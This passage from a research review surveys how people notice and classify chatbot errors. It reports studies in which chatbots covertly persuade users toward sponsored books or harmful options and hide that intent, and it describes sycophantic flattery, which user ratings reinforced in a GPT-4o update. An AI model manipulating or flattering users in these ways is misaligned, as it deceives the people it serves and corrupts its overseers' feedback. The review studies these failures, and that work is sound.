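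A user who searches outside the source and finds nothing can easily mistake that for proof of invention. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) call a statement *invented* if its subject can be shown not to exist, such as a "famous airplane kick" attributed to the footballer Lionel Messi. They call it *unverifiable* if the web neither supports nor contradicts it, such as a claim that Messi enjoys singing for his family. By contrast, *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) labels an added claim "nonfactual" if an internet search can't verify it.

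How well someone searches also matters. Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, had two experienced annotators check 1,448 medical claims from Twitter against PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They found evidence for or against 1,001 of them, but for 244 of those they had to rewrite their first search. In a sample of 50 successful rewrites, the most common change was to replace informal words with standard ones, such as "Rona" with "corona". The other 447 claims remained unverifiable, though the annotators were fairly or very confident that evidence existed for about a fifth of these. A lay user who searched in everyday words and gave up early would probably call some true claims inventions.

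A user who checks only that a cited source exists can miss that it doesn't support the claim. To catch this error, the user has to open the source and check the claim against it. Even then, the user may not be able to classify the error. It is a source contradiction if the chatbot retrieved the page and misreported it, but closer to fabrication if the chatbot produced the title from memory and attached a baseless claim to it. The page looks the same in both cases, and users can't always tell whether the chatbot opened it.

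Specialists also find such cases relatively hard. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers with labelled errors, compares experts' labels with those of a separate group of reviewers. Agreement between the two groups, measured by kappa, was 0.92 on whether an answer contained an error and 0.80 on the detailed type of error. The paper lists mismatched citations and wrong attributions among the types that need closer judgement.

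### Agreement among trained annotators

Niu and colleagues recruited annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields, gave them the source passages alongside each answer, and had them sort errors into conflicts with the passages and "baseless" additions. Two annotators labelled each answer independently, agreeing 91.8% of the time on whole answers and 78.8% on the exact words at fault. About 43% of the answers were labelled as containing a hallucination. Two people flagging answers at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time, so 91.8% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83. Neither agreement figure separately measures how often the annotators agreed on the type of error.

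*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether people can tell the two apart. For each of four languages, two trained native speakers compared an original text with a version in which a language model had been told to insert one error. They said whether the edit had changed a name, changed a relation between things, or added a statement with no counterpart in the original. The first two resemble contradiction of a source, and the third resembles invention. Kappa was 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi.

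These conditions were much easier than a user's. The annotators could find the altered claim by comparing the edited text with the original, and they never had to search for outside evidence. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) also removed the search, by giving two annotators verified answers and supporting evidence. With these, the two agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94 to 0.98 across answers from 17 models.

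Annotators agree less when they have to judge statements against the web. Mishra and colleagues gave 20 students 45 minutes of training and six error types to choose from. Pairs of students agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% of the time on the exact type of error.

### What crowdworkers can label

Crowdworkers are closer to lay users, but the published figures usually come from a selected few. When Thomson and Reiter advertised their basketball task, 18 people attempted the entry test, 10 of them without real effort. Three passed and agreed to do the work, and all three regularly watched or played basketball.

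Liu, Deb and colleagues' question was the most relevant of this group. They asked workers, who had also passed a test, whether each summary contained an *extrinsic* error (new information not in the article) or an *intrinsic* one (a misreading of the article). They collected three judgements on each of 100 summaries and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.56 for new information and 0.19 for misreadings.

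The two scores are hard to compare because misreadings were rarer. Across the full collection, workers marked new information in 59% of summaries and misreadings in 22%. If the 100 summaries had the same mix, a second worker would have confirmed a first worker's report of new information about 82% of the time (0.59 + 0.56 × 0.41) and a report of a misreading about 37% of the time (0.22 + 0.19 × 0.78). If workers agreed only by chance, the figures would be 59% and 22%.

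This is surprising, because a source contradiction is the one error that a user can confirm without leaving the conversation. A misreading may look familiar because it often reuses the article's names and numbers, while an added name is easier to notice. The workers also had an easier definition of invention to apply than the tenant does, because they only had to see that a detail wasn't in the article, not establish that it was false.

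Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected three crowdworkers' judgements on each of 4,942 summary sentences. Every worker had scored at least 85% on a test of the error categories. Agreement on whether a sentence was factual, measured with a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.58. Agreement on the type of error was 0.39 for sentences that all three workers considered wrong, so workers who agreed that a sentence was wrong still often disagreed about what was wrong with it.

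| Source | Judges | Measure | Error or not | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HalluTruthQA-4K* | Experts and reviewers | Kappa | 0.92 | 0.80 for detailed types |
| Mishra and colleagues | Trained students | Raw agreement | 75.1% | 60.3% |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Screened crowdworkers | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Liu, Deb and colleagues | Screened crowdworkers | Alpha | 0.53 | 0.56 for new information, 0.19 for misreadings |

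The rows can't be ranked because the tasks and measures differ. Within each row, though, people agreed less about the type of error than about whether there was one, except for new information in the last row.

Pagnoni and colleagues also published a confusion matrix for sentences on which two workers chose the same category and the third chose another. In most categories, the third worker often saw no error. This happened in 69.7% of cases where the other two had marked a pronoun or similar reference as having a wrong or missing antecedent, apparently because readers who have just read the article fill in the missing name themselves.

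The matrix also shows confusion between contradiction and invention. If an article reports that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying that they rejected it, or approved it in 2014, contradicts the article. When the majority chose the category for either kind of error, the third worker often chose "out of article", the category for information the article doesn't contain. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that people differ over whether an article gives them enough to verify a relation. But the matrix only compares workers with one another, so it doesn't show whether the majority was right.

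*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) presents Scarecrow, a set of error categories based on what untrained readers notice and developed through pilot rounds with 30 crowdworkers. In the main study, ten workers who had passed a paid training course marked errors in each paragraph. The text came from GPT-3 and older models, so the errors are cruder than today's. The table gives the average scores for one worker's marks against the combined marks of the other nine, in the four categories closest to the failures compared here.

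| Category | What it covers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-prompt | Text that is unrelated to the opening sentence or contradicts it | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Needs Google | Claims that a reader would have to look up | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Self-contradiction | Text that contradicts itself | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Encyclopedic | Facts that the reader knows are wrong | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Recall is low partly because nine people together will mark far more than any one of them. The differences between categories are more informative. Other workers usually agreed when one marked text as off-prompt, but rarely when one marked a fact as wrong, a judgment that depends on what each reader knows.

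Scarecrow has no category for fabrication. Workers would usually mark an invented person or institution as "needs Google", and they had instructions not to look such claims up. Readers using this scheme report that they can't judge a claim, which they can do reliably, and leave the diagnosis to someone else.

Agreement was lower still when people had to find their own evidence. Wührl and colleagues asked two groups to search PubMed and decide whether research supported each of ten medical claims. One group was nine master's students in computational linguistics, who stood in for laypeople, and the other was ten people with medical backgrounds recruited online. Average kappa was 0.24 among the students and 0.22 among the medical group. These scores reflect differences in searching as well as in judgement, and they rest on only ten claims. The two groups' majority verdicts matched on eight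 claims. On the other two, the medical group found support and the students found no usable evidence, a mistake that makes a true claim look invented.

No published confusion matrix appears to show how often lay users mistake fabrication for source contradiction, or the reverse. MedHalu might have come close, but Agarwal and colleagues break down results by error type only for language models and report laypeople's scores for all errors combined. A breakdown for laypeople would show which types they missed but not which they confused, because nobody asked them to name a type.

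### What users call these errors

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer-engineering students to describe hallucinations they had seen. These students know more about computing than most lay users, but they had no list of categories to choose from. One wrote, "I ask something and it gives another thing." Of their 87 comments about specific problems, nearly a quarter concerned wrong or non-existent sources, and invented information was the next most common problem. Another 14% described answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. Students also mentioned ignored instructions or attached files, the same wrong answer given repeatedly, and a chatbot that gave in when the user was wrong.

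Contradiction of a source did not emerge as a separate group. One student described a summary of a scientific paper that contained "fake statistics and references" missing from the original. The student had already concluded that they were fake, but a researcher would need to check further, because the statistics could be real figures from elsewhere.

Other users also recognise hallucinations by general signs of poor quality. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and 58% of those gave poor content quality as the main sign. One participant's description, "Answers were inconsistent or simply wrong", could apply to almost any error.

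Chance Beyer, who used AI for legal research, argues that the word "hallucination" has become too broad to help developers. Beyer's *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (2026), written with the chatbot Claude, proposes 22 patterns to replace it. The complaint is reasonable, but the patterns come from one person's project and would be hard for others to apply. In one pattern, for example, the model brings in irrelevant associations from its training data, which a user can't observe.

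The evidence suggests that people use "hallucination" for much more than fabrication, but not that they use it for every error. The students were asked for examples of hallucinations, so their answers can't show which errors they would have called something else. Fake sources and invented facts were still their most common examples. A better test would give people a mixture of errors and ask which ones are hallucinations. Researchers also define the term differently, so lay users aren't departing from a settled definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a hallucination as a confident wrong answer and finds that only 35% of recent papers on the subject do the same.

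People do accept finer distinctions when a survey offers them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 about five kinds of mistake: getting facts wrong, making up things that don't exist, saying things experts would disagree with, making typing or grammatical errors, and not following instructions. Most respondents thought each happened at least sometimes. About 21% thought AI often got facts wrong, and the same share thought it often said things experts would disagree with. The list did not include contradicting a document, and respondents did not classify actual errors.

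The survey also asked whether, why and how people check AI output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 25% described comparing the output with other sources, usually through search engines or websites. Some said they opened the links the chatbot gave, though one did so only "when I'm using the information for a consequential task". About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but people who check only then would miss a plausible fabrication.

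All of this is self-reported, and people may overstate in surveys how often they check. Kelley and colleagues don't give a separate figure for opening cited links, and people who open a link may not read far enough to see whether the page supports the claim. Some of the engineering students checked by asking the same chatbot for its sources or how confident it was. One who asked for sources reported that "it sent me fake ones that don't exist".

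## Recognising harmful content and manipulation

Looking something up might show that a statement is false, but it won't settle whether an answer is harmful, because people judge harm by norms they don't all share. When manipulation works, its target doesn't notice it and so doesn't report it. A shortage of complaints could therefore mean that manipulation is rare or that it is common and successful.

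### Lay raters and specialists on harm

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) offers the clearest comparison of lay raters with specialists. It used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across age and ethnic groups, and each rater judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings of each reply. In-house trust and safety specialists, who write the guidelines for this kind of rating, labelled the same conversations.

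The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the specialists said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. If the specialists called about half of the conversations unsafe, as the sampling plan suggests, then in every 100 conversations the crowd would have caught 20 of the 50 unsafe replies and raised 4 false alarms. Its recall would be 0.40, its precision 0.83 and its kappa with the specialists 0.32.

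Majority voting makes raters look more lenient as a group than they are individually, because a reply that 45 of the 104 raters call unsafe still counts as safe. Individual raters called replies unsafe 33% of the time, compared with 24% for the majority under the same assumption. The individual figure is closer to ordinary use because a chatbot user decides alone, although these raters were reading strangers' conversations and had nothing at stake in the advice.

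It is also hard to tell what the raters objected to. They answered 16 questions about each reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as promoting a brand. A single yes marked the reply as unsafe, so a rater who thought a claim was false and a rater who thought it was bigoted would count as agreeing. Aroyo and colleagues discuss only the overall verdicts, so their results measure detection of a very broad kind of failure and provide little evidence about diagnosis.

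### Reasons for disagreement

When a lay rater and a specialist disagree, the rater may be wrong, or the specialist's standard may leave out something the rater knows or cares about. In the tenant's case, a housing lawyer would object to the advice to change the locks. But the tenant may know that the landlord has twice come in unannounced at night, which also affects whether the advice is dangerous or sensible.

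In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for both explanations in the DICES ratings. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predicts the rater's verdicts from features of a conversation, such as whether the user makes a false claim or the chatbot changes the subject. They fitted another list to the specialists' labels, then identified the rules that appeared only in the rater's list.

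Some raters called safe replies unsafe because the user had written something harmful. The researchers count this as a mistake because raters were told to judge only the reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The specialists had labelled such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues think the first objection has merit, because the policy did not make clear whether changing the subject was an adequate response.

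Groups of raters also differed in what they considered unsafe. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe and raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe, though neither label is clearly wrong.

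Most of the groups had rules that flagged replies the overall majority considered safe, and a majority vote discards those objections. The researchers caution that their findings describe groups and can't predict what any one person will find harmful. They don't claim that age or education caused the differences.

These examples support the view that lay raters sometimes notice problems that the specialists' standard doesn't cover. But they all come from raters who were stricter than the specialists, whereas the crowd's majority verdict was usually more lenient. The fitted rules can only count towards a verdict of unsafe, and the researchers looked for rules that raters had and specialists lacked. Their method therefore can't explain the 30% of conversations that the specialists failed and the crowd passed. Raters may have missed real dangers in those conversations. The specialists may also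 have been applying company rules, such as a ban on endorsing products, that ordinary people wouldn't associate with harm. The analysis appears to include all 123 raters, so some of the misreadings of the instructions may come from the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues removed.

Raters also have to decide whose harm to consider. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, found that most raters judged an image less harmful to themselves than to other people, and that the gap varied between demographic groups. The researchers could not tell whether the groups had different people in mind or different ideas of how sensitive those people are. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), another image study, raters could choose from a list of reasons why an image might be harmful or write their own. They wrote 1,723 of their own, so the list evidently did not cover everything they wanted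 to say.

### Specialists disagree too

A user's disagreement with one specialist is weak evidence that the user is wrong if another specialist would have agreed with the user. Studies of mental-health chatbots suggest this could happen often. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts scored chatbot responses on several five-point scales. The most lenient expert's scores averaged 4.19 and the strictest expert's averaged 3.64. On how well the chatbot kept to proper boundaries, the strictest expert gave 332 of 360 responses a 2, while the most lenient gave every response a 3, 4 or 5, so the two disagreed on at least 92% of the responses.

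The same experts barely distinguished how severe a harm would be from how likely it was. Their severity and likelihood scores had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that they were mostly recording one overall impression of risk. A lay user who only complains that an answer "feels dangerous" is unlikely to be more precise than experts who had a separate scale for each.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians made 488 ratings of how concerning individual chatbot replies were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41, lower than the 0.49 between a clinician and an AI judge. The clinicians on *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle adolescents' mental-health conversations, held two practice sessions to align their ratings. They concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective, and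 found it hard to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety.

Clinicians can agree well when the question is narrow and the criteria are explicit. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians used a scoring guide to judge how chatbots responded to simulated users, some of them at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations, and their reliability was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The guide probably helped, but the task also differed from those in the other studies, so the figures can't show by how much. High agreement shows only that raters applied the same criteria, which could be incomplete. Lay users have no such guide at home, and we don't know whether one would bring their judgements closer to those of clinicians.

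### Noticing covert influence

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) breaks manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Users can't see a system's incentives or intent, but experimenters can build these in, so they know which conversations contained hidden influence. They can then measure separately whether people noticed the influence and whether it affected them.

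In bookshop experiments with 2,012 participants, Salvi and colleagues compared a search engine with several versions of the e-book chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another was instructed to persuade people to pick the sponsored books, and a further version was also instructed to hide that it was persuading them.

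In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. Some chatbots were neutral. Others had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and some of these also had a set of psychological tactics to use. The researchers counted the participants who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their feedback, without asking anyone whether they suspected one.

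Writing assistants can influence people while appearing only to save them typing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on biased autocomplete suggestions with 2,582 participants, most of whom were unaware of the bias.

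Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it, first for four weeks to get familiar with it and then for eight more. During those eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

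| Experiment | Measure of noticing | Who noticed | Effect on choice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, persuasion | Direct question about bias | 22.3% | 61.2% chose a sponsored book, against 26.8% with neutral descriptions |
| Salvi and colleagues, concealed persuasion | Direct question about bias | 14.6% | 40.7% chose a sponsored book, against 26.8% |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases, hidden incentive | Unprompted comments | 13.2% | 61.4% of decisions moved to a harmful option, against 28.3% with a neutral chatbot |
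| Sabour and colleagues, purchases, incentive and tactics | Unprompted comments | 28.9% | 59.6%, against 28.3% |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems, hidden incentive | Unprompted comments | 8.1% | 42.3%, against 12.8% |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems, incentive and tactics | Unprompted comments | 9.7% | 41.5%, against 12.8% |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinion of the suggestions | About a quarter did not call them reasonable and balanced | Views moved by almost half a point on a five-point scale |
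| Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion | Ratings of bias and persuasive intent | No share reported | Views moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, against 0.49 after one open conversation |

The figures for Williams-Ceci and colleagues come from Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. For purchases, Sabour and colleagues report in their abstract 62.3% with a chatbot that had a hidden incentive and 35.8% with a neutral one, which would make the effect somewhat smaller than the table shows.

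The shares of people who noticed bias aren't directly comparable, because asking about bias directly hints that it exists, while counting unprompted comments misses people who suspected it but didn't mention it. Some people also report bias when there is little of it. Salvi and colleagues give an overall detection score of 3.6% for the version of the bookshop with neutral descriptions, where 37.6% of the products that suspicious participants named were sponsored. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that about 10% of participants reported bias, and concealed persuasion raised that share only to 14.6%.

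A low rate of noticing also doesn't show how many people the chatbot swayed without their knowledge. Persuasion raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points, while 22.3% of participants reported bias. Even if everyone who reported bias was swayed, at least 12% of participants were swayed without reporting any. With concealed persuasion, the effect was about 14 points and 14.6% reported bias, so everyone who was swayed could have noticed. That is unlikely, but only a count of participants who were both swayed and reported bias would settle it.

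In Sabour and colleagues' purchase decisions, too, noticing manipulation more often did not mean being influenced less. Giving the chatbot psychological tactics more than doubled the share of participants who mentioned an ulterior motive, but it led people to harmful options about as often as the chatbot with only a hidden incentive. The groups were small, though. The percentages fit 11 of 38 people with tactics and 5 of 38 without, and a difference of six people could easily be chance.

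Disclosing advertising had a limited effect. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books and put a "Sponsored" label on them. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a fall from 61.2% that was not statistically significant. Some of these people may have liked the book, and a choice made after reading the label is harder to call manipulated. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier experiment with advertising in chatbot answers, 29 of the 60 people whose chatbot disclosed its sponsorship neither noticed the disclosure nor clicked on it. Others asked the chatbot whether it was advertising to them or told it to leave out the advertisements. A developer who counts only thumbs-downs and forms would miss these complaints.

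In the autocomplete experiments, telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift in their views. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Those participants could not have found the assistant's influence by checking their text for words it had written. However, calling the suggestions balanced is an imperfect sign that someone missed the bias, since people who already agreed with the suggestions would also tend to call them balanced.

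Users may also miss persuasion if they check a chatbot's praise for exaggeration but don't notice how little it says in favour of the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots almost always praised the sponsored books, but the two techniques most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. The chatbots chose their own techniques, so these associations don't show that the techniques caused the choices.

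A user who finds a real fault may still mislabel it. The harmful purchases in Sabour and colleagues' scenarios included products that did not exist. A user who discovered this would probably report a fabrication. The report would be true, but the developer might then try to fix the chatbot's knowledge and leave the hidden incentive in place.

Covert persuasion had much less effect in Velez and colleagues' field experiment. On a yes-or-no version of one question, it moved support by about one percentage point, indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. One reason is that 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. These participants shouldn't count as having failed to detect persuasion, because there was none to detect.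 In the bookshop, everyone had come for recommendations, and people's choice of a novel from an unfamiliar catalogue is easier to influence than their opinion on public policy.

The covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group on "trying to persuade" and 0.12 points higher on bias, both on five-point scales. If covert-group participants who never encountered the topic answered as the control group did, perceived persuasion rose by about 0.22 points among the 60% who did encounter it (0.131 / 0.60). Velez and colleagues conclude that participants noticed the persuasion. Some evidently did, but an average can't show how many, and participants were not asked what the chatbot was trying to persuade them of. They also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

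Hiding the persuasion seems to have reduced suspicion and persuasion by about the same proportion. Measured in standard deviations, the covert chatbot had about 9% of the open conversation's effect on opinion (0.034 / 0.36) and 8% of its effect on perceived persuasive intent (0.128 / 1.55). The comparison is rough because participants rated the open conversation immediately afterwards but rated the covert chatbot on their general experience of it. Participants in the covert group were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as the control group, so the doubts they expressed in the survey would have been hard to detect from usage figures.

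### When a failure arrives as praise

*Sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much, is a failure that pleases the people it affects. Like manipulation, it can influence people without giving them good reasons, but it can arise without anyone planning it. Researchers define it differently. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* limits the term to answers that affirm a user's stated belief regardless of whether it is correct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also includes answers that endorse the user's actions or self-image. Users can check a belief against the facts, but they have no similar way to check a chatbot's claim that they behaved well in a quarrel.

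Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. The forum's verdicts were votes by strangers who had also heard only one side, so some of the models' answers may have been defensible.

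The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read an answer that either took their side or did not. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. For the imagined conflicts, the figures were 62% and 28%.

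People may notice flattery and enjoy it, so a high rating doesn't show that they overlooked it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, for which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Other people then judged the writers from those paragraphs. AI help made the writers seem more opinionated and more competent, among other changes. Writers objected to many of these distortions, yet they preferred the AI-assisted text even when the researchers had pointed the distortions out.

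Chatbots with hidden incentives can earn good ratings too. In each of Sabour and colleagues' manipulated groups, between 76% and 87% of participants found the chatbot helpful. The researchers take this as a sign that people were largely unaware of the manipulation, but people can find a chatbot helpful and still suspect its motives. In the purchase group whose chatbot used tactics, 78.9% found it helpful and 28.9% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, which adds up to more than 100%, so at least a few people did both.

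Sycophancy seems to be most common on topics where users have the least to check answers against. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to the results, which the software developer Willison quoted on a blog, 9% of these conversations contained sycophantic behaviour, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

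A developer who counts ratings can easily mistake sycophancy for good performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people describe a quarrel in which they were at fault. Fifty get an answer that takes their side and give it 20 thumbs-ups and 2 thumbs-downs. The other fifty get a candid answer and give it 10 thumbs-ups and 8 thumbs-downs. Judged by thumbs-downs, the candid answer fails four times as often. Praising a sycophantic answer distorts the ratings more than overlooking an invented statute does, because it records a failure as a success instead of just leaving it uncounted. If the developer trains on the ratings, the praise also makes the sycophancy more likely to recur.

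User ratings contributed to a faulty update of ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update to the model, GPT-4o, added users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs to the scores that guided its training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

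Users' approval also helped the update pass its final checks, as the small number who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' positive signals. It finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. User feedback was also among the signals the company was watching over the weekend when it realised something was wrong. People may like a flattering answer at first and object after several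 days of flattery, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

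## When users notice nothing or say nothing

Sycophantic answers can earn praise, but many failed answers get no response. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how many by having language models label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Potts and Sudhof sampled English conversations and excluded those that were adversarial or explicit or that the chatbot had refused immediately.

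The models found a failure in 62,557 conversations (63%). Of these, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible, because the user complained, corrected the chatbot or repeated the request. The remaining 9% were mixed, because the user reacted to some problems but not others.

### How the models found failures

In the first stage of labelling, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tagged each conversation turn by turn for 63 kinds of signal, such as a factual error by the chatbot or frustration from the user. In the second, Opus 4.6 read a short report of the tags, without the conversation, and labelled whether there had been a failure, whether the user had reacted, and which of eight patterns the failure fitted.

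Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it produced the most agreement between models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 10,000 conversations contained a failure and whether it was visible. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.84 when they read only the reports and 0.62 when they read only the conversations. But two models that read the same report will tend to agree even if the report is wrong. The models agreed much less on the tags that went into the reports, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.55 for answers that missed the user's intent. Potts and Sudhof report no comparison with human labels.

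The 63% could be too high, because the problem signals include answering without first asking a clarifying question, which many users wouldn't call a failure. It could also be too low, since models can overlook problems that matter to users. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint, then selected the cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem. When a stronger model compared the two revisions in real conversations, it preferred the fixed one in only 34% to 54% of cases.

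Those percentages are uncertain because a model also labeled which revisions had fixed the problem, and its labels agreed poorly with a human check (kappa 0.24). For errors the researchers planted, agreement was much higher (kappa 0.81), but the judge still preferred the fixed answer in only 55% to 81% of cases.

The table shows seven of the eight patterns. The eighth, "mystery failure", is for failures that fit no other pattern, and the models used it for only ten conversations.

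| Pattern | What happens | Agreement between two models (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The conversation ends with the user's need unmet and no complaint | 0.81 |
| Silent mismatch | The chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different request, and nobody points this out | 0.73 |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it | 0.92 |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with the user's original goal | 0.32 |
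| Partial recovery | The user or the chatbot spots a problem, but the correction is incomplete | 0.43 |
| Death spiral | The chatbot keeps giving much the same answer despite corrections | 0.80 |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it | 0.54 |

Walkaways, silent mismatches and confidence traps were the most common patterns by far. These patterns describe how a conversation went wrong, so they don't correspond exactly to kinds of failure. A confidence trap could involve a fabrication or a source contradiction, and no pattern is specific to harmful content or manipulation.

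### What the 79% leaves out

If a user sends one message and leaves, any failure in that conversation counts as invisible, whether the user believed the answer, spotted the error and fixed it, or gave up. About 63% of the sampled conversations had only one user turn. When Potts and Sudhof counted only conversations with more than one user turn, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%.

The paper's figures imply that most of the invisible failures came from one-turn conversations, although the paper argues otherwise. If half the failures in longer conversations were invisible, the other half were visible or mixed. The whole sample had only 13,189 visible and mixed failures, so longer conversations can have contributed at most about 13,000 invisible ones. At least 36,000 or so, about 73% of all invisible failures, therefore came from one-turn conversations, in which the user had no chance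 to object.

The 50% is a better estimate of how often users say nothing when they could, but it is also imperfect. People may continue a conversation because something was wrong with the first answer, which would make failures in longer conversations unusually visible. Even long conversations contain no reaction to the last answer.

Silence also doesn't show that the user missed the error. The instructions to the labelling model define an invisible failure as one the user "did not catch" or did not react to, so the label can include errors that users noticed but didn't mention. Laboratory participants overlook many falsehoods, but they had to rate every answer, whereas WildChat's users could notice a falsehood and close the window without replying.

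### The re-run with newer models

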